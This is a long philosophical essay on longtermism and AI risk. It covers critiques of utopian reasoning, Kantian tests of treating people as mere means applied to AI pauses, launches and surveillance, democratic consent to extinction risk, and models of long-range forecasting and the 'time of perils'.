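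*Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the claim that survival may not be the biggest problem. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which we survive will on average be only 10% as good as the best one we could achieve. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The percentages are illustrative, but if the real numbers are anything like them, a longtermist should care a great deal about which future we get.

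MacAskill has since proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state of society well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe and would let people with different moral views keep arguing and bargaining before anyone made irreversible choices. Because viatopia is a waypoint, it comes closest to answering Popper. It is also the goal people alive now could most easily share, since most would want to avoid catastrophe and tyranny anyway.

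### Torres and Crary

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism, thinks it repeats the utopian pattern. In *Against Longtermism* (2021), an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Torres argues that longtermists combine a vision of a vast and wonderful future with a willingness to add up its value, and that people who believe in such a future may come to think almost anything is permitted to secure it. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, gave a similar warning that year, comparing the role of the far future in longtermism to that of communism in the minds of Lenin and Stalin.

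Torres relies on longtermists' own writing. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom said that from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, we can often begin by ignoring all effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects are little more than tie-breakers.

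Torres also uses an example from Häggström, who takes existential risk very seriously. The head of the CIA tells the American president that somebody in Germany is working on a weapon to kill all of humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody knows who this person is or where in Germany they are. A president who goes by expected value might decide to destroy all of Germany. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, removing a one-in-a-million risk saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation, about 12 billion for every person in Germany.

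Longtermists have several replies. In his sentence about ripples, Bostrom also calls the disasters tragic for the people they affected, and he compares their size with the whole of human history. Greaves and MacAskill dropped the remark about tie-breakers from the 2021 version, and their moral constraints rule out atrocities. Ord tells readers who want to protect humanity not to be fanatical, act without integrity or take irreversible steps on their own. None of these people would bomb Germany, and Torres can grant all this and still worry that some readers will keep the calculation and forget the constraints. But that worry is a prediction about how people will behave, and quotations from philosophers are weak evidence for it.

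A more basic reply is that preventing extinction does not commit anyone to a particular society. People who want to live under socialism, in a free market or in a monastery all need to be alive. Preventing lock-in, where one regime or set of values becomes permanent, likewise leaves later people free to decide how to live. Popper's own address supports this reply, because he feared that new weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade, and the international institutions he hoped for were partly meant to prevent war. If AI might kill everyone now alive, preventing that would remove a definite evil without requiring an ideal society.

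This answers the charge that longtermists have a blueprint. It doesn't address Berlin's worry about sacrificing the living, because avoiding extinction can justify extreme measures just as well as building utopia can. The president in Häggström's example has no ideal society in mind and only wants humanity to survive. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which Torres also cites, is closer to real policy. Bostrom considers what the world should do if some future invention lets almost anybody destroy civilisation. He describes one possibility in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems check the recordings for signs of trouble. He says this might be necessary in such a world and recognises that it could enable tyranny. Still, it would take away nearly all the privacy of people alive now for a purely defensive goal.

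Crary, also a philosopher, criticizes the pattern from the left in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023). She objects that longtermists judge the world from an abstract standpoint where huge numbers of possible lives crowd out concern for present injustice, and that they look to technology for solutions while leaving alone the economic arrangements that cause much of the harm. In her view, the promise of a splendid future mostly protects the powerful, because it lets rich people who build dangerous technology present themselves as humanity's guardians. This criticism concerns how people use the theory, so it could be correct even if Greaves and MacAskill's argument is sound. Crary also thinks the institutions themselves need to change deeply, whereas Popper wanted gradual reform. He would have asked her, too, for a list of definite evils and direct remedies.

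Both critics tend to treat longtermism as a single project, but plans for AI differ in how much they resemble the old utopias. The view in the LessWrong post, that a moderate risk of extinction is better than missing out on superintelligence, is fairly close to what Herzen's sceptic attacked, except that some of those taking the risk might live to enjoy the result. People who want a pause ask the living to wait, but partly to protect the lives of those same people. The caryatid image fits a pause badly unless it lasts long after it has stopped making present people safer.

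### If the target is narrow

The reply that longtermists prescribe no final state works best if many different futures would be good enough. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this is probably false. They imagine a future that most people would call a utopia, with plenty for everyone, personal freedom and little suffering. One serious moral mistake might still cause it to lose most of its potential value. For example, its people might make poor use of the galaxies they settle, or mistreat digital minds without realising it, just as many past societies kept slaves while thinking well of themselves.

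They suggest that the value of a future may work more like a product than a sum. Suppose it depends on ten separate things, and a society gets each of them 80% right. The future is 80% as good as it could be if we average the scores, but only about 11% as good if we multiply them. On this view, few possible futures are near-best, and a society could easily fall short of one even if nearly everyone in it were content.

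This brings back much of Popper's problem. If surviving with the wrong values loses about 90% of what is possible, someone with different values is almost as great a threat as an asteroid. A company that is sure it knows the right values would have a strong reason to build them into a superintelligence before its rivals build in theirs, and it might regard a public vote as an intolerable risk. People alive now may think that peace, health and freedom for their grandchildren would be a triumph, but with such a narrow target, that future would count as mostly a failure.

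MacAskill and Moorhouse draw the opposite practical conclusion, for a reason Popper would have recognised. If the target is narrow and we don't know where it is, anyone who takes control and aims at it will very probably miss. They therefore want to prevent concentrations of power and give people time to reflect. They also hope that groups with different values can trade. For example, people who care most about Earth and its traditions could keep the solar system as they like it while others used distant galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

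This is a good argument against a planner who admits to being uncertain, but it has less force against one who is certain. Popper faced the same difficulty and conceded that argument cannot reach people who will not listen. He looked to institutions that can tell aggression from defence and resist the aggressor. Keeping the future open would need something similar, such as laws that stop any company or government from using superintelligence to take permanent control.

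The target may also be wider than *Better Futures* suggests. If each extra galaxy of happy people adds less value than the one before, a modest civilisation that avoids terrible wrongs could already be close to the best possible, and forcing sacrifices on the living would gain little. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that how narrow the target is depends on which moral view is right.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that even a society that only wants to keep its options open may have to lock in some rules, such as free speech and limits on power, to stop any one set of values from taking over permanently. He calls this the lock-in paradox. Present people would have to live under those rules and help enforce them, but they would also benefit from them at once, as Herzen's sceptic thought workers should. For instance, limits on using AI to seize power would protect citizens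 now as well as their descendants, whereas a thousand-year ban on leaving the solar system would offer people alive today very little.

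## Whether long-termist AI plans treat present people merely as means

Popper took the phrase about treating people as a mere means from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Popper applied it to whole generations, but Kant was writing about how one person may treat another. Under Kant's Formula of Humanity, we must treat the humanity in every person always as an end, "never merely as a means". By humanity he meant our capacity to act on rational principles and choose our own ends. The word "merely" leaves room for people to use each other in ordinary dealings. A client uses a mason to build a house, and the mason uses the client to earn money, and Kant saw nothing wrong with either.

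Kant thought the ban on treating people merely as means was absolute, but he did little to explain it beyond giving an example. In the example, a man borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says the lender cannot possibly agree to this treatment. Philosophers disagree about what "cannot" means here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* reviews the tests they have proposed.

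### When using someone is wrong

These tests apply only when someone is using another person. The philosopher Samuel Kerstein defines using a person as deliberately doing something to or with them to achieve an end, and intending their presence or participation to help achieve it. For example, an usher at a concert might shove a spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony. The usher acts on the spectator deliberately but does not use him, because the spectator is only in the way.

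The strictest test requires actual consent. Kleingeld (2020), in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, argues that we use people merely as means unless we make it a matter of moral principle to use them only with their genuine consent. They must know what end they are serving and what it will require of them. It is not enough that they happen to agree. In Kleingeld's example, a genocidal dictator picks victims for medical experiments. One of them, a utilitarian, consents because he thinks the benefits to humanity will outweigh his own agony. The dictator would have experimented on him anyway, so she still uses him merely as a means. Kleingeld adds that a duty to help does not replace consent. Even if a selfish man ought to give to a good cause, we may not trick him into it.

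Critics find this test too strict. An emergency doctor may try an experimental technique on an unconscious patient, as part of a study, because nothing else could save him. G. A. Cohen imagined someone who positions herself so that another person's body shields her eyes from the light. Both act without the other person's consent but don't seem to do anything wrong. Kleingeld (2024) answers critics of the account in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*.

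The British philosopher Onora O'Neill proposed a test of possible consent, which requires that people be able to prevent their use by refusing. A mugger's victim cannot do that, and neither can Kant's lender, who does not know that the borrower's promise to repay is false. But suppose you lie to your sister-in-law about your afternoon plans because she would give away your wife's surprise party. She cannot refuse to play a part she doesn't know about, yet many people see nothing wrong with the lie, perhaps because she would share your aim.

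Kleingeld has a different objection to the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard's version of this test. A very altruistic man could agree to die so that surgeons could use his organs to save five people. Consent to the operation is therefore possible, so a surgeon who took the organs by force would seem to pass the test. Kahn replies in *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* (2022) that Korsgaard identifies an action partly by the principle behind it, so taking organs by force is a different action from accepting them as a gift.

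One of two further tests Parfit discussed is whether the person would have sufficient reason to consent, counting impartial reasons as well as self-interested ones. This test permits a great deal. If a bystander drops a pedestrian through a trapdoor to stop a runaway train, killing him but saving five others, the pedestrian has good reason to refuse but arguably also sufficient reason to agree. Kleingeld finds no support for this reading in Kant. The test would also be a poor safeguard against longtermist plans, since anyone who thinks saving five lives can give a man sufficient reason to die will probably think a fair chance of saving 10²⁴ can too.

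Parfit's other test concerns attitude. We use someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, ignoring their well-being and moral claims and being ready to treat them however suits our purposes. Parfit pointed out that a gangster may see a barista this way and still do nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Kahn answers that the gangster's view of the barista matters if it is part of the principle he acts on. Whoever is right, a useful question is what a planner would do if mistreating people became the quickest way to succeed.

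### Using, neglecting and harming

If I let you drown when I could easily save you, I am not using you. Kleingeld says letting you drown is still wrong, because Kant's Formula of Humanity also requires us to treat people as ends, and one of Kant's examples is a man who refuses to help anybody. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity*, a reply to Kleingeld, objects that if the ban on treating people merely as means covers only the people we use, the duty to treat people as ends should be limited in the same way. We would then owe nothing under the Formula to anyone we ignore, so the paper proposes rewording the principle.

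Following a suggestion by Parfit, some Kantians add another kind of mistreatment, which they call treating people as mere things. Someone who walks past a badly injured stranger treats him like a heap of rags by the road. The fault is indifference, and the world's poorest people often suffer it because nobody has any use for them. Avoiding this fault does not require helping everyone. People who would help unless it required an extreme sacrifice, or who already do a lot for others in great need, are not indifferent.

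Harming people as a side effect is different again. A pilot who bombs enemy soldiers may foresee that bystanders will die, but the bystanders' deaths contribute nothing to the mission. The pilot may still be acting wrongly, for example if waiting an hour would have spared them. A rough test of whether a plan uses the people it affects is whether it would work as well if they were somewhere else. The bombing would work as well with the bystanders elsewhere, but a kidnapping would fail without its victim.

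### Bednets, pauses, launches and cameras

Suppose a donor funds AI safety instead of malaria nets. A child who goes without a net contributes nothing to the donor's plan, which would go just as well if she lived in a country without malaria. The donor is not using her, and therefore is not treating her merely as a means, regardless of her consent or the donor's attitude toward her.

Neglect is a more plausible complaint. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls longtermists "shockingly dismissive" of dangers that could kill huge numbers of people but not end humanity. That may be true of some donors, but a donor who thought hard about malaria and concluded that AI safety would save more lives is not indifferent to children who have malaria. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023) found that people with strong longtermist beliefs report more moral concern for present generations than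 the general population does, and are less inclined to dehumanise outsiders. This is evidence against a general charge of contempt, though a questionnaire cannot show how people would act when the interests of present and future people conflict.

Hupfer argues in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships* that one such donation is harmless but a long series of them could cause serious harm. Hupfer compares the series to a law that never mentions a minority group but gradually shifts resources from it to a better-off group, leaving the minority much worse off after ten years. The comparison supports a complaint of unfairness, but that complaint is easier to make against a government, which owes all its citizens fair treatment, than against thousands of separate donors who never owed the money to malaria patients in particular.

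*Philosophy Against the Present* quotes a passage that is harder to defend. In a 2013 dissertation, the longtermist Nicholas Beckstead concluded that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive and so do more for later generations. A charity that chose its patients on this basis would be using the ones it saved, since it would be counting on their future work, though they would presumably not mind. The patients it left to die for being less productive would have a much stronger complaint. The charity would not be using them, but it would be treating them as mere things.

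Donors can also be treated merely as means. A charity that raised money with photographs of malaria patients and spent it on AI safety would be using its donors much as Kant's borrower uses the lender.

Next, suppose a government slows down AI and this delays medical advances. The pause would protect people just as well if everybody were healthy, so it does not work by keeping anyone ill. The government does not use the companies it restrains either, because they are in the way, like the spectator on the balcony. So this charge fails too. But the government does stop others from helping, like a policeman who holds back a man trying to throw a rope to someone in the water, because the bridge he wants to throw it from may collapse onto a crowd. The policeman needs good evidence that the bridge is unsafe, and he should look for another way to get the rope to the person in the water. Similarly,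 the government should have good evidence of the danger, let safe medical uses continue, and pay for other research into the diseases that will kill people in the meantime. If it did none of this, the old and the ill could fairly complain that it had neglected them. And if officials exaggerated the danger to win votes for a pause, they would be using the voters.

Suppose a company builds superintelligence for the sake of a great future, knowing that it might kill everyone. The company is not using most of the people it endangers. The danger to a farmer in Bolivia, for example, does nothing to help the launch, and the company would be happy for him to be safe. His complaint is that the company is gambling with his life. The company gains nothing from him, but that does not make imposing this risk on him any less serious.

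The company does use some people. Its customers pay for the research, and its models may be trained on what those customers write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether using information that comes from a person counts as using the person. If it does, agreeing to the terms of service wouldn't be enough to meet Kleingeld's test, because customers would have to know what they were contributing to. A company that released a dangerous model and relied on the public to find the model's faults would be using people as test subjects. Whether it also regarded them as mere tools would depend partly on how it reacted if most of them told it to stop.

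Parfit's rational-consent test is little help here, because applying it mostly means repeating the calculation of whether the gamble is a good one. If the launch made a great future more likely, people might have sufficient impartial reason to agree to it. But by Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, haste that adds to the danger makes a great future less likely, which would give them impartial reason to refuse.

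The charge of treating people merely as means is strongest against the surveillance state in Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where everyone wears cameras and microphones. The state deliberately records every citizen to prevent a catastrophe. A defender might reply that it records innocent people only to rule them out, like a guard searching a crowd for a bomber, whose job would be easier if nobody else were there. This defence fails if the system has to learn what normal behaviour looks like from everyone's recordings, or if citizens have to report on their neighbours, because the plan then depends on the participation of innocent people.

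If surveillance to prevent a catastrophic attack uses the people it watches, it fails both the actual-consent and the possible-consent tests. The state could not let people opt out, because anyone planning an attack would do so. But people cannot opt out of taxes or jury service either, so unless ordinary governments use their citizens merely as means every day, individual consent must be the wrong standard for a state. Most citizens would also share the aim of not dying in a catastrophe. The attitude test is better at distinguishing between surveillance systems. A state that needed a court's permission to view recordings, and quickly deleted the rest, would show some respect for the people it watched, while one that used its cameras to monitor the political opposition would treat citizens as tools.

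Barrett and Schmidt describe another way to understand what such a state would do wrong. On republican theories of freedom, people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never exercised. Even a well-meaning government that put a camera around every neck would dominate its citizens in this sense. A Kantian research project, *Towards a Kantian Realm of Ends and Means*, lists exclusion and paternalism among the ways of mistreating people without using them. Both could apply to a government that set up the cameras for people's own good without asking them.

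### Consent to a gamble with everyone's lives

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines sitting in a taxi with two close relatives as a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even less right than the driver to take such a chance, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an AI disaster, vastly more lives are at stake, and the people at risk have not been asked, as the passengers were.

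Doctors need informed consent from each patient, but Häggström accepts that this rule does not work for projects that affect whole societies. If every affected person had a veto, hardly any large project could go ahead. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that any weaker rule would not be informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population. He thinks this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw no sign of either.

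Häggström objects to gambling with other people's lives, whoever the gamble is supposed to benefit, so his argument is not specifically about longtermism, and a longtermist who puts safety first may entirely agree with it. His main example is GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release as a useful product for millions of customers. The argument also applies to anyone who would launch superintelligence early to save people now dying of old age, which is sometimes the best choice in Bostrom's timing model. Häggström has come to think that appealing to distant generations is an "impractical detour", because the threat to people alive now is reason enough to act.

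Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. People would therefore have to consent to the total risk of the whole programme rather than vote on a single model.

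It is not obvious whose consent to seek. Everyone on Earth would bear the risk, but Häggström looks first to regulation in the United States, where the leading companies are, and then to binding international agreements. Americans can stop their own companies from endangering foreigners without asking the foreigners first. But they make up about 4% of the world's population, and even a unanimous American vote to take the risk could not give consent on behalf of everyone else.

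Häggström does not say how large the majority should be. With a bare majority, 51% of voters could risk the lives of the other 49%. Democracies do let majorities make decisions that will lead to some deaths, for example about speed limits, but a losing minority can normally campaign to change the law, which would be impossible after an extinction. Many constitutions require two-thirds of a legislature for changes that are hard to undo. That seems a reasonable minimum here, though Häggström's argument gives no reason to prefer it to 80%, and more than two billion children would have no vote. He cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race to superintelligence. They are good evidence that the companies lack the public's consent, although many respondents will have thought little about the subject.

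People who are already dying might object that nobody asked for their consent to delay the launch. A company that decides on its own to delay does not need their consent, just as a taxi driver who stays behind a barrier does not need his passengers' permission, even if one of them is in a hurry to get to hospital. A legal ban does need democratic authority, because the state is stopping people who want to go ahead. An ordinary majority should be enough, since a later vote can lift the ban. This will not comfort someone who dies before that vote, even though a launch that killed everyone would have killed them too. Such deaths are a good reason to review a ban regularly.

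Future people cannot consent to anything we do, so the most we can ask is what they would agree to. According to Barrett and Schmidt, the political theorist Ludvig Beckman denies that present governments rule over future people, because later generations can repeal our laws. This is a fair point about most laws, but nobody could undo human extinction or a regime with permanent control. Suppose every living adult voted for an AI plan that risked both outcomes. If everyone died, no future people would exist to complain, but if the plan led to a lasting tyranny, many future people would have an objection that the unanimous vote did not answer.

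### Democracy and legitimacy

Cautious longtermists also need public agreement, because a treaty, a long pause or a surveillance system would restrict what people may do. Barrett and Schmidt describe three common views of what gives a state the right to rule: the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that it can justify to all reasonable citizens despite their different values. Citizens do not generally vote for longtermist priorities, so a government that pursued them secretly would have trouble justifying its rule on any of these views.

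Barrett and Schmidt suggest that the state may be able to justify extinction prevention to all reasonable citizens, because extinction threatens them too. That justification would cover a pause that made people alive now safer, but not extra years of waiting that could benefit only later generations. They also cite a survey by Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, in which most legal professionals and laypeople thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. This finding is encouraging for longtermists, but someone can support that general aim and still reject a specific measure, such as having to wear a camera.

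A more radical reply is that the electorate should not be limited to the living. Some theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and others that everyone bound by it should. Future people seem to qualify on both views, although the non-identity problem and Beckman's argument cast doubt on this. But somebody alive today would have to represent them, and if each future person counted equally, that representative could outvote everyone now living on every question. Barrett and Schmidt mention institutions designed to represent future generations, which could give future people some influence without letting their representatives decide everything.

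Another suggestion relies on emergency powers. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that an emergency can make normally illegitimate state actions legitimate, such as those many states took during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that climate change may be an emergency of this kind. A longtermist could say the same about AI. Barrett and Schmidt expect most theorists to disagree, because few believe that a state can make itself legitimate just by doing enough good. They also think a government that declared a permanent emergency should alarm longtermists, since it might turn into the lasting tyranny that longtermists hope to prevent.

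### Whether the limits hold when the stakes are astronomical

Greaves and MacAskill can reply that their argument never permits using people merely as means, because the duty they defend applies only when acting on it violates no serious moral constraint. Barrett and Schmidt discuss a version for institutions that lacks this safeguard. In it, when a great deal of good is at stake, that good largely outweighs other moral considerations, such as justice and legitimacy. They acknowledge that many people find this hard to accept, but they cite John Halstead, who argues that nearly all major theories of democracy allow us, when enough is at stake, to use whichever procedure gives better results. If the far future always makes the stakes high enough, democratic consent matters only when it leads to good decisions.

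Barrett and Schmidt point out that longtermists have practical reasons to support democracy. Democracies tend to respect human rights more and rarely fight one another, and authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and democracies did better in it. This evidence gives present people some protection, but it would not restrain rulers who were convinced their case was the exception.

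Hupfer argues that moral limits cannot rescue longtermism. If the ban on causing serious harm is absolute, repeatedly putting the far future first is wrong, and longtermism fails. If the ban can give way when enough lives are at stake, it will always give way, because there could be tens of trillions of future people. The first half of this dilemma is weak because it counts a long series of donations to other causes as causing serious harm. Someone can accept an absolute ban on causing serious harm and still think that donors who choose other causes over bednets do not cause malaria.

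Kerstein thinks the ban on using people merely as means can sometimes be overridden, and many people would agree if using one person without consent were the only way to save a million from a nuclear attack. This exception becomes a real problem if it applies whenever a million lives are at stake in expectation, because almost any plan that reduced the risk of extinction would then qualify. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, reducing the risk by one part in a billion billion would be enough. On their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, it would take a reduction of 1 in 100 million.

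But in the nuclear example, the million people are already in danger and using the one person will almost certainly save them. A longtermist could hold that using someone merely as a means is permissible only in cases like that, where it will very probably prevent a catastrophe and nothing else would. A 1-in-100-million reduction in risk would be far too small to qualify. The longtermist would then have to explain why it is right to multiply tiny chances by huge numbers when choosing a charity but wrong when deciding whether to violate someone's rights. A natural answer is that rights exist to protect people from that kind of calculation.

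Even under this stricter rule, a surveillance state might be justified in an extreme case. Suppose there were strong evidence that Bostrom's scenario was about to come true and that only constant monitoring could prevent a catastrophe. The danger to people now alive would be enough to justify making them wear cameras, and the wearers would be among those saved.

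## Whether far-future effects can be predicted and how small chances should count

A government that made everyone wear a camera would need strong evidence that the cameras would prevent a catastrophe. A donor to AI safety imposes much less on other people, but any plan for the far future assumes that what we do now will still make a difference after a hundred years. Most actions probably won't, for example because a later parliament may repeal a new law, or because somebody else would soon have made the same discovery.

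Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives several reasons for pessimism about predicting far-future effects. Experts often forecast politics and economics badly, and do worse the further ahead they look. In complex systems, a tiny change can make a huge difference later. It is hard to find anyone in history who correctly foresaw the effects of their own actions centuries ahead. Tarsney thinks the obstacle is ignorance, not lack of power. Someone who knew the chances of every result of every action could put civilisation on a better course by writing a book of instructions, but nobody knows what to write in it.

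### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing existential risk would raise the chance that a civilisation exists in 1,000 years, when Tarsney's far future begins. That benefit lasts until a later event cancels it. For example, a new catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take humanity's place if humanity had died out.

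Suppose such events happen at an average rate of r per year. The chance that none has happened after t years is then e^(−rt). If humanity never leaves the solar system, the expected value of the grant is

p · v · ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the amount by which the grant raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years, v is the value of civilisation per year, and T is 500 million years, roughly when the Earth may become uninhabitable. Unless r is extremely small, this comes to about pv/r, so halving the rate doubles the value.

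Tarsney chooses a very low figure for p. If all of humanity worked only on survival for a thousand years, it could surely raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In the other version of the model, people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star. The number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. The table gives the value of the existential-risk grant as a multiple of the health grant.

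| Cancelling events per year | Average wait for one | Humanity stays in the solar system | Humanity settles the stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humanity settles space, the expected benefits of acting for the far future exceed those of acting for the present as long as events that would cancel the action's long-run effects occur at a rate below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. Without space settlement, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

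These thresholds depend heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies that $1 million cuts the risk by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. If that translated fully into a better chance of surviving the first thousand years, the grant would be the better choice even without space settlement, as long as the rate was below 0.006 a year, or about 45% a century. So for AI, the guess about what the money achieves matters as much as the guess about how long the benefit lasts.

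The philosopher David Thorstad, who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, thinks the best option is rarely the one that is best for the long term. *The scope of longtermism* argues that this happens in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. A summary by Harris gives three reasons. The effects of most actions fade quickly. When they do last, we often can't tell whether they will be good or bad, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out in our estimates. And even if an excellent option exists, we may never think of it.

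One reply is that a donor needs only one project that escapes all three problems. If asteroid detection does, donors can fund it, however many other projects have effects that fade. This reply works for a philanthropist who is free to choose any project, but it doesn't help an official who must choose between two designs for a school when no one can predict their effects in the year 3000.

### The record of long-range forecasts

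Tarsney knows of no set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead that anyone could use to measure accuracy. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of shorter-range forecasts for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. He found a few large studies, all with serious limitations. He considered scoring old forecasts himself, but decided the results would probably not justify the effort.

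Since then, researchers have scored some forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. *Long range subjective probability* covers questions about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which nobody could settle until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. The researchers had picked subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

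The evidence from economic statistics is similar. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of some long-horizon macroeconomic forecasts*, tested six statistical methods on 136 data series, most covering about 150 years. Some of the methods were well calibrated up to 25 years ahead, but not at 50 years. A method is well calibrated if results fall within its predicted ranges about as often as they should. Good calibration is a modest achievement, because a forecaster can get it by giving very wide ranges.

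In a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, the economist David Bernard tried to measure how fast uncertainty grows as predictions reach further ahead. He took eight trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya, with results up to 20 years later, and used a statistical model to predict the later results from the early ones. To avoid comparing easy questions with hard ones, he compared predictions of the same result made different lengths of time ahead. For example, a researcher can predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years using either two years of data or six. The error grew gradually and roughly linearly with the length of time ahead.

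Bernard then asked how far to trust an estimate of some future benefit if you start out expecting no effect. The answer is to multiply the estimate by

1 / (1 + noise/prior),

where "noise" is the variance of the forecast error and "prior" is the variance of your initial expectations. If the error keeps growing in a straight line, the multiplier eventually falls to 10%. The study puts this at 561 years in its summary and 1,600 years in its main text, and Bernard warns that other assumptions give wildly different results.

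This kind of discount shrinks much more slowly than Tarsney's. Suppose a project promises the same benefit every year for a billion years. Without any discount, the far future contains ten million times as much benefit as the first century. With Bernard's multiplier, it contains between 16 and 34 times as much, depending on which of the two figures is right. The far future still contains more benefit, but one wrong assumption could erase the difference.

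It isn't clear that evidence about cash grants applies to extinction. The effects of a grant mix with everything else that happens to a family, but extinction is permanent. To value survival, we need to know whether our efforts reduce the danger now and whether humanity would survive later dangers, but not what people will be doing in the year 5000. Bernard and Eva Vivalt wrote a chapter on the wider question for *Essays on Longtermism*. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to it, they stress incomplete data and the unpredictable dynamics of technology and society.

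### The time of perils

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% this century and in every later one. If we get through this century, we can expect about ten more, counting the one in which disaster strikes, because 1 divided by 0.1 is 10. Eliminating this century's risk would raise our chance of getting those ten centuries from 90% to 100%. The expected gain is one century, or ten billion lives.

If the risk were 50% in every century, humanity could expect only two more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add half of that, again one century. Thorstad has used this result against longtermists who think the danger is very high, because if it stays high, protecting humanity now mostly leaves it exposed to the next danger.

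The expected gain is much larger if the risk falls permanently after this century. If it fell to one in 10,000 per century, we could expect 10,000 more centuries, and removing a 10% risk now would gain 1,000 of them. If it fell to one in a million, the gain would be 100,000 centuries. The belief that we are living through such a short, dangerous period is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

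Greaves and MacAskill's totals depend on extinction risk staying low or falling to a low level. Even their lowest estimate, 10¹⁴ future lives, requires 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each. At a constant extinction risk of 10% per century, the figure would be 10¹¹. On their other assumptions, AI safety would then save 0.1 lives per $100, only four times as many as bednets, and pandemic prevention would do less than a thousandth as much good as bednets.

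Some longtermists expect AI to end the period of high existential risk. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a safe superintelligence could remove many other existential risks. It might design vaccines within hours of an outbreak, deflect asteroids, and detect anyone building a weapon that could destroy civilisation. The danger from AI itself might come mainly from the first superintelligent system, which could help make its successors safe if it is safe itself.

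There are good reasons to doubt that the time of perils will end. Tarsney notes that settling space protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes but gives limited protection, if any, against engineered diseases or a hostile superintelligence. Most of the dangers that worry people now were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so solving them might leave us facing new ones. AI could create many of these, and rival AI systems might be no more peaceful than rival states. The risk would also have to fall a thousandfold and stay that low. An AI strong enough to guarantee that could probably also crush any rebellion, so the surest way out of the time of perils looks much like the permanent regime that longtermists fear.

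Tarsney's own model keeps the risk constant after the first thousand years, when any time of perils may already be over. It does not assume that there is such a period.

### Not knowing which way an effect goes

A donor who believes in a long future may still not know whether a grant makes it better or worse. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In the mildest cases, the unknown effects are accidental. If you give a stranger directions, you may change which child she later conceives, and one of that child's descendants might start a war or prevent one. You have no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so it seems reasonable to ignore both.

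The decision is harder when there are good reasons on both sides. AI safety research might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also bring a dangerous system sooner by making powerful systems reliable enough to sell. If the evidence is consistent with anything from a fall in risk of 2 in 100,000 to a rise of 1 in 100,000, some reasonable estimates favour the grant and others oppose it. Multiplying by 10²⁴ lives raises the stakes but doesn't help the donor choose between those estimates.

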